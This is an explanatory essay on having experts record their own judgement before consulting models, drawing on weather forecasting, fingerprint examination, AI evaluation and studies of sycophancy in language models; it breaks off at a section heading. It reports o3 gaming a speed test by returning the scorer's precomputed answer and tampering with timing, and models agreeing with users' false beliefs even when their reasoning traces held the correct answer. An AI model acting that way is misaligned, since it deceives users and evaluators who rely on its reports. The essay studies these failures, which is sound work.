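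The 08:05 entry records a fall in dew point and a change in wind. It doesn't mention a "dryline", which is what forecasters call a boundary between moist and dry air, because identifying one is an interpretation. Experts can disagree about interpretations even when they have the same evidence. Sanders (1999) recounts a 1991 workshop at the US National Meteorological Center, where highly experienced analysts could not agree where the fronts lay in a case of average difficulty. A colleague can check a dew point of 8 °C against the station report, but would have to repeat the analysis to check a front.

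A description becomes a formality when the expert writes it to fit a conclusion already reached. In an X-ray report, "a white patch in the lower right lung" describes what is visible and allows for other explanations, while "findings consistent with pneumonia" only names a diagnosis.

### Hypotheses and probabilities

A second hypothesis protects against settling on the first explanation that fits, but only if it is believable. In the example, the forecaster could have met the requirement without thinking by setting "storms" against "snow". One useful test is whether a competent colleague might defend the alternative. The hypotheses should also not overlap, and together they should cover everything that could reasonably happen, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

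Recording a view as a probability prevents an expert from later reading a vague phrase as agreement with the model. "Storms possible" fits both a 10% chance and a 60% chance. Numbers can also be uninformative, as when an expert writes 50% for every difficult case or gives a range of 5% to 95%.

People who forecast political and economic events often start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases, and only then look at the details of the case. Vivid details tend to draw attention away from the base rate, and starting with it makes it harder to ignore. The storm forecaster's base rate is 30%, or odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. If a sharp moisture boundary is twice as common on days with storms as on days without them, observing one doubles the odds to 0.86. If a warm layer this strong is only three-quarters as common on storm days as on other days, the odds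 then fall to 0.64, a probability of 0.64 ÷ 1.64 = 39%. The forecaster rounds this to 40% and divides it between hypotheses A and B.

The arithmetic assumes that the boundary and the warm layer are separate clues. It would also count the boundary twice if the 40 past days had been chosen because they had a boundary. Choosing the comparison cases is a judgement, and someone who wants a high number can usually find cases that produce one. Recording which cases were used at least lets others dispute the choice.

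The best evidence for this practice comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments that ran for four years and were sponsored by the US intelligence community. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11% over a control group. The training included looking for comparison cases, but the researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from that part. The experiment also did not test whether people should form a view before consulting a model.

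### Conditions for changing your mind, and a locked record

After seeing a model's answer, an expert can easily find a reason to dismiss contrary evidence. This is harder if the expert has already decided what evidence would change their view. The condition must be specific, and observable in time to act on. "I would reconsider if the situation changed" is too vague, and a condition that depends on tomorrow's weather comes too late. The 08:35 entry gives temperatures, times and new probabilities, so a colleague taking over at noon could apply it.

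The time lock protects against experts misremembering their first view. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published a study in which people estimated the chances of different outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An expert who has seen the model's answer could misremember their first view in the same way, and sincerely report having agreed with the model all along.

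An expert can revise a locked record by adding later entries, each with its own time, while the first entry stays legible. Software can withhold the model's output until the first entry is saved, but it cannot make staff think about the case, and under pressure they will learn to type "normal, 80%" and click through. The sociologist Phaedra Daipha, in *Masters of Uncertainty*, compares US forecast offices with newsrooms, busy on ordinary days and verging on understaffed in emergencies. An office like that cannot spend 50 minutes on every question. A two-minute record with one line of description, two hypotheses and their probabilities is better than a long form that staff fill in after looking at the model's output.

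### Diagnosis before prognosis in weather forecasting

Meteorologists distinguish diagnosis, working out what the atmosphere is doing now and why, from prognosis, predicting what it will do next. They traditionally diagnose by drawing on a printed map of station reports. In *Subjective Analysis*, a University of Oklahoma lecture, student forecasters work through the atmosphere level by level. At around 9 km they draw lines of equal wind speed to find the jet stream. At the levels below they look for large waves in the flow, then for warm or moist air moving in. At the surface they draw pressure, dew point and temperature, and mark the boundaries between air masses. They finish by comparing their map with a computer analysis and noting what is missing from each.

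The lecture's rule is to base every forecast on observations and use models to fill the gaps. The National Weather Service gives forecasters a sequence of questions that also starts from a diagnosis based on observations. To decide whether to include rain or snow in the local forecast, forecasters ask how strongly the air is rising or sinking and whether it will be wet or dry. Then they ask how extreme the weather could become.

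According to the US Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Hand Analysis Example*, its tornado and severe thunderstorm forecasters draw surface and upper-air maps by hand many times a day because drawing makes them take the time to understand the current weather thoroughly. In *Hand Analysis in a Digital Age*, Boustead, Wells and colleagues (2020) concede that finding a computer map takes seconds and drawing one by hand takes considerably longer. They argue that forecasters get some of the time back because people remember what they have drawn and don't need to keep returning to the screen. Better recall of a map may help a forecaster, but the supporting research is about drawing and memory in general and doesn't show that hand analysis improves forecasts.

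The forecaster can also use the observations to check the model's starting state. Every weather model begins from an estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, and an error in that estimate can spoil the forecast. In the example, the forecaster opens the model at 08:41 and looks at its estimate for that morning before looking at the afternoon storms it predicts. The model has a dew point of 22 °C at the airport, where the instrument read 19 °C. One station proves little, since the model's figure is an average over several square kilometres. If neighbouring stations also report dew points 2 or 3 degrees lower than the model's, the model's air is probably too moist. Moister air makes storms easier to produce, so the forecaster would then have a specific reason to doubt the predicted storms. The same check would be worth much less for a forecast a week ahead, because the weather then depends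 on conditions far beyond the local map.

Doswell and Schultz (2006), in *On the Use of Indices and Parameters in Forecasting Severe Storms*, warn against the related confusion of treating storm indices as forecasts. These indices summarise how favourable conditions are for storms. An index calculated from the morning balloon describes conditions that morning. The forecaster still has to work out how heating, wind and moisture will change it by the afternoon, which is most of the problem in the example.

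### Snellman's warning and the forecaster's role

Leonard Snellman, head of scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, described a habit he called "meteorological cancer" in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977). A forecaster could come to work, accept the output of the weather models and of Model Output Statistics (MOS), a system that converted the models' output into local forecasts, "put this into words, and go home". The forecaster's own knowledge never entered the forecast. Snellman partly blamed incentives, because forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticized if they were wrong but seldom praised if they were right.

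Snellman credited automation with most of the improvement in forecasts since the late 1950s, and wanted computers in local offices so that forecasters could run small models, call up past cases and animate weather maps. But he objected to a plan, then popular with some managers, to have people forecast only the first few hours and leave the rest to the machine. He argued that a forecaster who accepted the machine's guidance every ordinary day would be like an athlete who never practised and was then sent into a decisive game.

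His evidence came from a programme that began in December 1975. Each week his region ranked its forecast offices by how far their rain probabilities improved on those of MOS, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 40% forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it doesn't. The gap between forecasters and MOS had been narrowing for several years. In the first winter of the rankings it widened again, and the region issued its best rain probabilities to date. For the two later forecast periods, forecasters beat MOS by more than they ever had.

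The result is encouraging, but it compares one winter with earlier ones and has no control group. The weather may have suited the forecasters, or the gain may have come from competition. The programme also did not require forecasters to look at observations first. They had the MOS figures throughout, and Snellman reports that the rankings made them more interested in the guidance and more willing to apply their own skills. The result is therefore better evidence for the effect of incentives than for the effect of looking at observations before guidance.

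Some of his other figures are hard to interpret. At 16 airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the times when cloud came below 1,000 feet, and MOS predicted 11%. The official scoring system rated the two sets of forecasts about equal. Snellman thought this was a fault in the scoring, since low cloud is what pilots most need to know about. He may have been right, but anyone can catch more low cloud by predicting it more often, so the comparison also needs the false alarms. His weakest case was a six-year dip in the quality of Chicago's forecasts. He thought it might be a symptom but said he would need more information to establish that.

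Later writers mostly shared his worry. Lance Bosart, a meteorologist at the University at Albany, wrote in 2003 that forecasters who routinely relied on models instead of thinking for themselves were at high risk of failing badly when the atmosphere behaved unusually. In *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, Stuart, Market and colleagues summarised a 2004 forum of up to 200 meteorologists. Most participants agreed that model output was guidance, not truth. Forecasters complained that producing text and graphics could take up more of the job than diagnosis. Drawing on earlier work by Charles Doswell, Stuart and colleagues distinguished experience in the mechanics of issuing forecasts from experience in diagnosis and prognosis. Only the second adds much to a model when dangerous weather is close.

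One suggestion at the forum was that forecasters should become managers who step in at critical moments, as airline pilots do. Snellman meant his example of the athlete to discredit this arrangement. The cockpit experiments that began research on automation bias also make the comparison with pilots less reassuring than its supporters intended.

*Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in 2024 and 2025 with 50 duty forecasters. Their most important source of knowledge about a model was comparing its output with observations, shift after shift. They wanted to see a machine-learning model run alongside a traditional one for at least 6 to 12 months before trusting it as much. They also wanted tools to show how well each model had done over the previous six hours.

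In one exercise, the forecasters placed notes on a board to rate how well models forecast different kinds of weather and how confident they were in each rating. They were confident in 81% of the ratings, and 60% were unfavourable to the models. Several of the faults they named, such as winter nights forecast too warm, match known weaknesses. But the exercise did not check the ratings against a record, and a forecaster may remember a missed storm better than twenty quiet days the model got right. The forecasters also asked that machine-learning output be physically realistic. That is a reasonable minimum, though a model can produce a realistic storm in the wrong place.

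No controlled test appears to show that forecasters who analyse observations first make better forecasts than those who open the model first. The Norwegian workshops did not compare the two orders. In an older technical memorandum, Liles, a forecaster who had routinely analysed maps in detail for years, describes numerous cases in which this revealed features that conventional maps missed. He did some of those analyses after the event, when it is easier to know what to look for. The practice is also less useful than it was in 1977, because models now take in far more observations than a person can plot. The reasons for doing it are that it can reveal local errors in the model's starting state and that it keeps forecasters in practice.

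### Fingerprints and the order of evidence

Forensic science has a formal rule for the order in which examiners see evidence. In linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, an examiner studies the trace from the crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, and documents its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise the first analysis, within limits, but has to record the change.

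After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, an automated search suggested the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield as a possible source of a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. FBI examiners declared a match, and the authorities held him for two weeks before the Spanish police identified another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had seen features in the blurred print because they were clear in Mayfield's. The FBI then began requiring examiners to document a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's.

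Documenting a trace before comparison makes backward reasoning visible but doesn't stop it. In a 2015 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 170 examiners marked the features of a trace before and after seeing the comparison print. They added or removed features in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. Many of these changes were probably legitimate, since a clear print can help an examiner notice a real detail in a poor one. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the corresponding features after seeing the comparison print. A supervisor with both versions could have spotted the problem at once.

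An automated search also ranks its candidates, and the ranking can influence the examiner. In an experiment published in 2012, Dror and colleagues added 3,680 search lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners. Each list held 15 prints, and the researchers varied the position of the true match. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Examiners were more likely to make false matches near the top of the list, and some did so even when the true match was further down.

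Paying more attention to the first candidate is sensible in ordinary work, because the software usually ranks the true match highly. But an examiner cannot learn from a high rank whether the ridges on two prints correspond. Documenting the trace first would not remove the ranking's influence, since the examiner still sees the ranking later. A laboratory can address that separately by hiding the scores and shuffling the list, though this adds some time when the software had ranked the true match first.

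### Reading transcripts before grades

People who test AI systems face a similar choice. An AI agent leaves a transcript of what it wrote, the commands it ran and the results. There may be thousands of transcripts, so evaluators often rely on an automatic score, or on a summary or grade written by another language model. Someone who reads the grade first can easily treat the transcript as an explanation of that grade.

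Scores can be wrong in either direction. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher investigating the failures found, among other faults, that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after corrections and a change in the software that ran the agent. Sayash Kapoor, one of the test's creators, attributed the rise from 42% to 78% to the software and the rest to corrected grading, so about a sixth of the tasks had been wrongly marked as failures.

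In a 2025 report on cheating by AI models, the evaluation organisation METR described the opposite error. It had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster version of a program. o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the engineering was excellent.

An evaluator can adapt the forecaster's record by drawing transcripts at random and writing down what the agent did in each before looking at the grade. The hypotheses might be that the agent solved the task, that it cheated, or that the grader or the task was faulty. Drawing at random, rather than reading highlights chosen by a model, keeps the model's selection from shaping the evaluator's first view. Random reading can still miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 5% of runs, 20 transcripts have a 64%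 chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 50 have a 92% chance. Once the evaluator knows what to look for, automated searches are better at covering the remaining transcripts. As in weather forecasting, the documented cases show that reading raw evidence finds errors, but not how much it matters to read it first.

### When the first view hardens

The main objection to forming a view first is that this view is itself an anchor, and writing it down may make the anchoring worse. In a 1955 experiment on conformity, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had people judge the lengths of lines while others gave wrong answers. Participants who had first written down their own judgements conformed less. A human-first workflow is meant to protect experts in the same way, but the same commitment could make them resist a correct answer. The veterinary radiologists who read first and then seldom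 revised may have done this.

Doctors make a related error, called premature closure, when they stop considering alternatives once a diagnosis seems to fit. A 2005 review of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, by Mark Graber and colleagues, found that premature closure was the most common single cause. The reviewers knew how each case had turned out, which makes it easy to see where a doctor should have kept looking. They also studied only errors, so the review cannot show how often stopping early leads to the right diagnosis.

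A 2015 experiment by Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues poses a stronger challenge to the case for forming a view first. The researchers gave 297 British general practitioners nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before gathering further information. Another gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of other diagnoses they could not yet rule out. The early list raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points over a control group that saw no list, while the late list had no clear effect.

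The estimates for the two lists overlap, so the experiment does not firmly establish that an early list is better than a late one. The early list also offered possibilities without indicating which was right. It may have helped by keeping alternatives open before the doctors committed themselves, as writing down a second hypothesis is meant to do. The doctors in the late group had already given a single verdict and were asked to reconsider it using the list.

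Supporters of the recording procedure can reply that several hypotheses with probabilities are easier to revise than one verdict. Changing a forecast from "no storms" to "storms" means admitting a mistake, which moving from 40% to 55% doesn't require. Some evidence suggests that considering alternatives helps. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. Those who had to think of reasons the price might be wrong were less influenced by it, though it still had some effect.

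Other evidence is less favourable. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues reported in 2019 on 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom used analysis of competing hypotheses, a method of comparing each piece of evidence with every explanation. The method had mixed effects on their tendency to favour one hypothesis, and may have made their judgements less consistent. The trained analysts also skipped some of its steps. A long procedure can fail because people don't follow it or because it adds errors. The reply is therefore plausible but unproven, and it supports a short record more than an elaborate one.

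The conditions written at 08:35 may do more than the probabilities to reduce anchoring on the first view, because they commit the forecaster to changing it if they are met. At 13:00 the airport reports 27 °C under unbroken cloud. The forecaster adds a new line to the record, "storms 15%, still overcast and cool", and leaves the morning's entry of 40% unchanged.

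## Asking the model without steering its answer

Anything in a prompt can affect a language model's answer, including the user's opinions, so an expert who mentions a hypothesis may get it back as apparent confirmation. This tendency to agree with the user's stated view is called sycophancy. It is a particular risk when experts form a view before consulting the model, because they already have one to reveal.

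For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German doctors training as general practitioners. Nine said they used AI to check a judgement they had already formed. One said that, with no senior doctor to call, they would think a case over, ask the AI and "really just want it confirmed".

A model's agreement is weaker evidence the more often the model would also agree with a wrong view. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis. Asked neutrally, the model names that diagnosis 90% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement should then raise the doctor's confidence to 82%. If the doctor states the diagnosis first and those rates rise to 95% and 60%, agreement should raise it only to 70%, even though the model's reply may read the same. These rates are invented, but experiments show that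 stating a view makes a model more likely to agree with it.

### How training can produce sycophancy

Many developers tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

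There is evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the same preference in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the 11 models they tested took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more certain that they were right.

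*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. If every agreeing answer has the same reward advantage, the effect in that setting is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward advantage ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. Suppose the model agrees with mistaken users half the time, and people prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The standard formula for such comparisons gives the agreeing answer a reward advantage of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the trained model agrees with mistaken users about 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this calculation, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

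Approval may not be the main cause, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate example answers, before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences.

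Their result doesn't fully rule out approval training as a cause, because example answers often come from other language models that have already been through it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, also found that the later stages of training increased agreement with a user's stated preference in all four open model series he examined. The preference stage had the largest effect in one of them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* attributes some of the conflict between studies to measurement, because a test that counts changed answers cannot distinguish a model that gives in easily to users from one that was never sure of its answer.

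### Sycophancy in current models

Parikh put 20 personal decisions to 106 models, each a choice between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat. When the user wrote "I've settled on" one option before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the plain question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. When the user instead added "right?" to the end of a claim, many newer models agreed less than with the plain question, but the same models agreed more when the user simply stated the preference. They seem to resist a particular phrasing rather than the pressure to agree.

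A model can adopt a user's wrong belief even when the question has a right answer. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 medical cases, with another language model playing the patient. After the first diagnosis, the patient insisted on a belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted a wrong belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was a close alternative to the right answer. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted a close alternative in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations.

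Some movement towards a close alternative may be reasonable, since real patients sometimes know things about their illness that they have not mentioned. That reason does not apply to an invented disease, which Gemma-3-27B, an open model, adopted half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted.

The models also changed their leading diagnosis when a patient voiced only mild doubt and named no alternative, and they did so more often than for most patients who named a belief. When the patient proposed a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, and in about 26% of conversations it changed to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. So if an expert says "I'm not sure about that" and the model changes its answer, the expert has learned little about the case.

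The longer a user argues for a false claim, the more likely a model is to endorse it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who held a false belief and tried a new argument each turn. On 100 factual questions, four commercial models endorsed the falsehood in 25% to 51% of conversations within five turns, and in 65% to 97% within 25. These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct position at the start. Few professionals would argue for 25 turns, but an expert can hint at their own view many times over a long working session.

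Developers have reduced some forms of sycophancy. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update in spring 2025 and released one on 29 October 2026 to make ChatGPT's free versions less flattering. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues reduced sycophancy in five models by rewarding resistance to pressure separately from factual correctness.

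Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models found a less favourable trend. Nearly half the weaknesses had disappeared, but sycophancy had grown, according to a Russian news article by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different behaviour. A model that no longer opens with "Excellent question!" may still adopt the user's diagnosis, which is the more serious fault for an expert user.

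### When the patient has already chosen a diagnosis

People who state an opinion usually present the evidence in a way that supports it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A language model played both a neutral patient, who gave a full and balanced account, and a biased patient, who had settled on a plausible wrong answer, stressed the findings that fitted it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose one of four answers.

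The researchers varied whether the patient had a preferred answer but not how strongly the patient held it. They also tried giving the models extra instructions and having a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, produce the final answer from the finished conversation.

| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, model told to consider all medical aspects | Biased patient, o1-mini gives the answer |
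|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 65.8% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo ended up no better than guessing, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected if its errors were random.

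Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points in all six models, and the two strongest regained about half of what they had lost. The more targeted instructions did worse. Asking the model to look for bias in the patient's account lowered accuracy in two models, and asking it to separate objective facts from subjective claims lowered it in four.

The second model's large gains need careful reading, because o1-mini was a better diagnostician to begin with and also improved the answers for neutral patients. When o1-mini answered from the first model's transcript, it still scored between 5.5 and 14.8 points lower for the biased patient than for the neutral one. When it spoke to the patients itself, the gap was only 2.1 points. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the slant survived in the transcript, which also contained the first model's replies.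 If so, an expert who wants a second opinion should give the second model the original findings rather than the first conversation.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier and the patient was unusually stubborn, so the study doesn't predict how much accuracy a current model would lose. It also can't separate the effect of the stated belief from that of the slanted evidence. Manoranjan and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and found that the belief alone still influences newer models.

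### A procedure for asking

Suppose a doctor has examined a 61-year-old woman who has been breathless for three days, and has recorded heart failure at 60%, pneumonia at 25% and a blood clot in the lung at 15%. The doctor opens a fresh session, with any memory of earlier conversations turned off, and types:

> A 61-year-old woman has been breathless for three days. Her findings are [all of them, including normal results and tests not done]. What are the five most likely main causes? Give a probability for each, and a probability that the main cause is not on your list. Name any second condition that may also be present. Which single observation would best distinguish between the first two causes? If the findings are not enough to rank the causes, say so.

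The doctor saves the answer and repeats the prompt in new sessions, with the findings in a different order. Only then does the doctor disclose a view:

> One proposed cause is heart failure. Using only the findings above, make the strongest case against it, and cite the finding behind each point. Then do the same for the other leading causes.

The first prompt asks an open question because questions draw less sycophancy than statements. Dubois and colleagues compared questions such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" with statements making the same claim. Replies to the statements scored higher on a 15-point sycophancy scale, by 24% of its length, and the gap was wider when the user expressed conviction. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. The topics had no right answers, and two of the three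 models tested also did the scoring, so the size of the effect may differ for diagnoses. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief. An open question goes further by not mentioning X.

The prompt leaves out the doctor's view, but the order and wording of the findings can still influence the answer. In *CLIMB* (2026), which tests models on patients with two illnesses, GPT-5.6 identified the illness whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. The doctor therefore reorders the findings between runs and asks about a second condition. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models were less accurate when patients told the same facts in their own voice, and did better after restating the account as a clinician would. A restatement can lose details, so the doctor should compare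 it with the original.

Repeating the question shows how stable an answer is. If pneumonia comes first in four runs out of five, the model's support for it is weaker than a single run would have suggested. The doctor should decide on the number of runs in advance, because stopping at the first agreeable answer steers the result by selection. If heart failure comes first in only 30% of runs, a doctor who already favours that diagnosis has an 83% chance of seeing it come first at least once in five runs (1 − 0.7⁵).

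Asking for the case against each cause produces arguments on more than one side. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested a similar idea by prompting models to consider what they would answer under the opposite assumption. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, while direct instructions not to be sycophantic had moderate effects and sometimes backfired. The doctor should treat the resulting arguments as a list of things to check, because the model will produce a case against heart failure even if heart failure is the right diagnosis.

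| Step | Cost | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Entering the case again, without useful context from earlier | Mistakes the model makes unprompted |
| Evidence without a view | Copying out every finding, including the normal ones | Findings the expert never looked for, or described in loaded words |
| Ranked causes and a separating observation | A longer answer to read, and perhaps another test | Probabilities that don't match how often the model is right |
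| Repeated runs | Several times the reading and computing | An error that every run shares |
| Disclosure and the case against | Time spent on weak objections | A change of answer that reflects pressure and not evidence |

Selected evidence is the hardest of these problems to solve. A doctor who suspects heart failure may check both ankles for fluid but never ask about a recent long flight, which would point towards a clot. Rewording the prompt cannot supply the missing answer. Asking the model which observation would separate the possible diagnoses helps a little, because it can send the doctor back to the patient. Pasting in the original test results avoids loaded summaries. Having a colleague take the history again helps more but takes much more time.

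No trial appears to have tested this whole procedure. The main reason for experts to withhold their view until the end is that a model can repeat it even when told to think independently, as the system in the clinician trial did with doctors' answers.

### Whether to ask for explanations

A model's explanation often makes its answer more persuasive without making its mistakes easier for an expert to spot. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when image overlays showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. The overlays often highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which could have alerted clinicians to the bias, but the small difference between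 the two drops could be due to chance.

Newer work mostly agrees. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

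Explanations have helped in other experiments. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance among people solving mazes with an AI's help when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Heatmaps also roughly halved the radiologists' errors on planted advice, perhaps because the heatmaps came from an analysis that contradicted the advice.

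The difference seems to be how easily the explanation lets someone test the answer. Anyone can trace a highlighted route through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit. But a clinician shown an overlay on an X-ray must still judge whether the highlighted area matters, which takes nearly as much skill as reading the image. Liu and colleagues also report that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. An expert should therefore ask for the findings behind each claim, or for sources they can open, rather than for a general account of the model's reasoning.

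A general account may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Tang and colleagues examined reasoning traces, the working text that some models produce before replying. Among the turns they analysed where a model gave in, between 50% and 89% had traces that still contained the correct position. One trace described agreement with the user as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the correction was missing from the reply. A user who read only the reply would have seen what looked like a sincere change of mind.

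### Whether stated uncertainty helps

The evidence on stated uncertainty is somewhat more favourable. In experiments by Steyvers and Kim, hedged wording helped people judge answers. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, showing an AI's confidence helped people decide when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

Two conditions probably account for the difference. The stated confidence has to match how often the model is right, and the person needs a better source of judgement when that confidence is low. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it claims 90%, the number encourages over-reliance. Liu and colleagues report that language models tend to give high confidence whether or not their clinical answers are correct. If the model and the expert struggle with the same cases, the expert may have nothing better than a guess even when the warning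 is accurate. The probabilities in the doctor's prompt are therefore mainly useful for ranking the causes until someone has compared them with outcomes.

### What the system can do

Software can handle parts of the procedure. It can withhold the model's answer until the user has entered a view, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and it can prompt the user for their reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe a teaching framework, DEFT-AI, in which trainees state their own diagnostic reasoning before they see the AI's recommendation. The software must also hide the user's entry from the model until the model has answered.

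Once the expert and the model have each given a view, the system can flag any disagreement and show which findings each relied on. The system can also decline to answer. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 100 cases but declines the 20 that are hardest for it. It would have been right on 12 of those, so it is right on 73 of the 80 it answers, or 91%. However, experts lose those 12 correct answers on hard cases, where they may need help most.

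Developers have published guidelines that support some of this behaviour. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI wrote that the assistant was there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". According to Tom's Guide, the October 2026 version includes honesty and human autonomy among its five central values and drops most detailed instructions on style. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The test results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 are better evidence of how the models behave than these documents, which describe what developers are aiming for.

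Study modes more directly prompt users to think first. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025 that responds to a student's question with hints and further questions, and Google and Anthropic introduced similar modes the same year. The closest evidence is a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than a group without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm on the exam, but its users still scored no higher than the group without AI.

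The trial measured what students could later do alone, so it is more relevant to maintaining experts' skills than to getting today's diagnosis right. Teachers had also written the correct solutions and common mistakes into the hint-giving version's instructions. A system advising a doctor on a new patient has no answer key, and its hints can steer the doctor just as a stated diagnosis can.

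## Combining the expert's view with the model's

The expert now has both their own answer, recorded before seeing the model's output, and the model's answer. If both are numbers, the best way to combine them depends on how large each one's errors usually are and how often both err in the same direction. Experts who combine them intuitively often do worse than they would by accepting the better of the two.

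### Weighting two estimates

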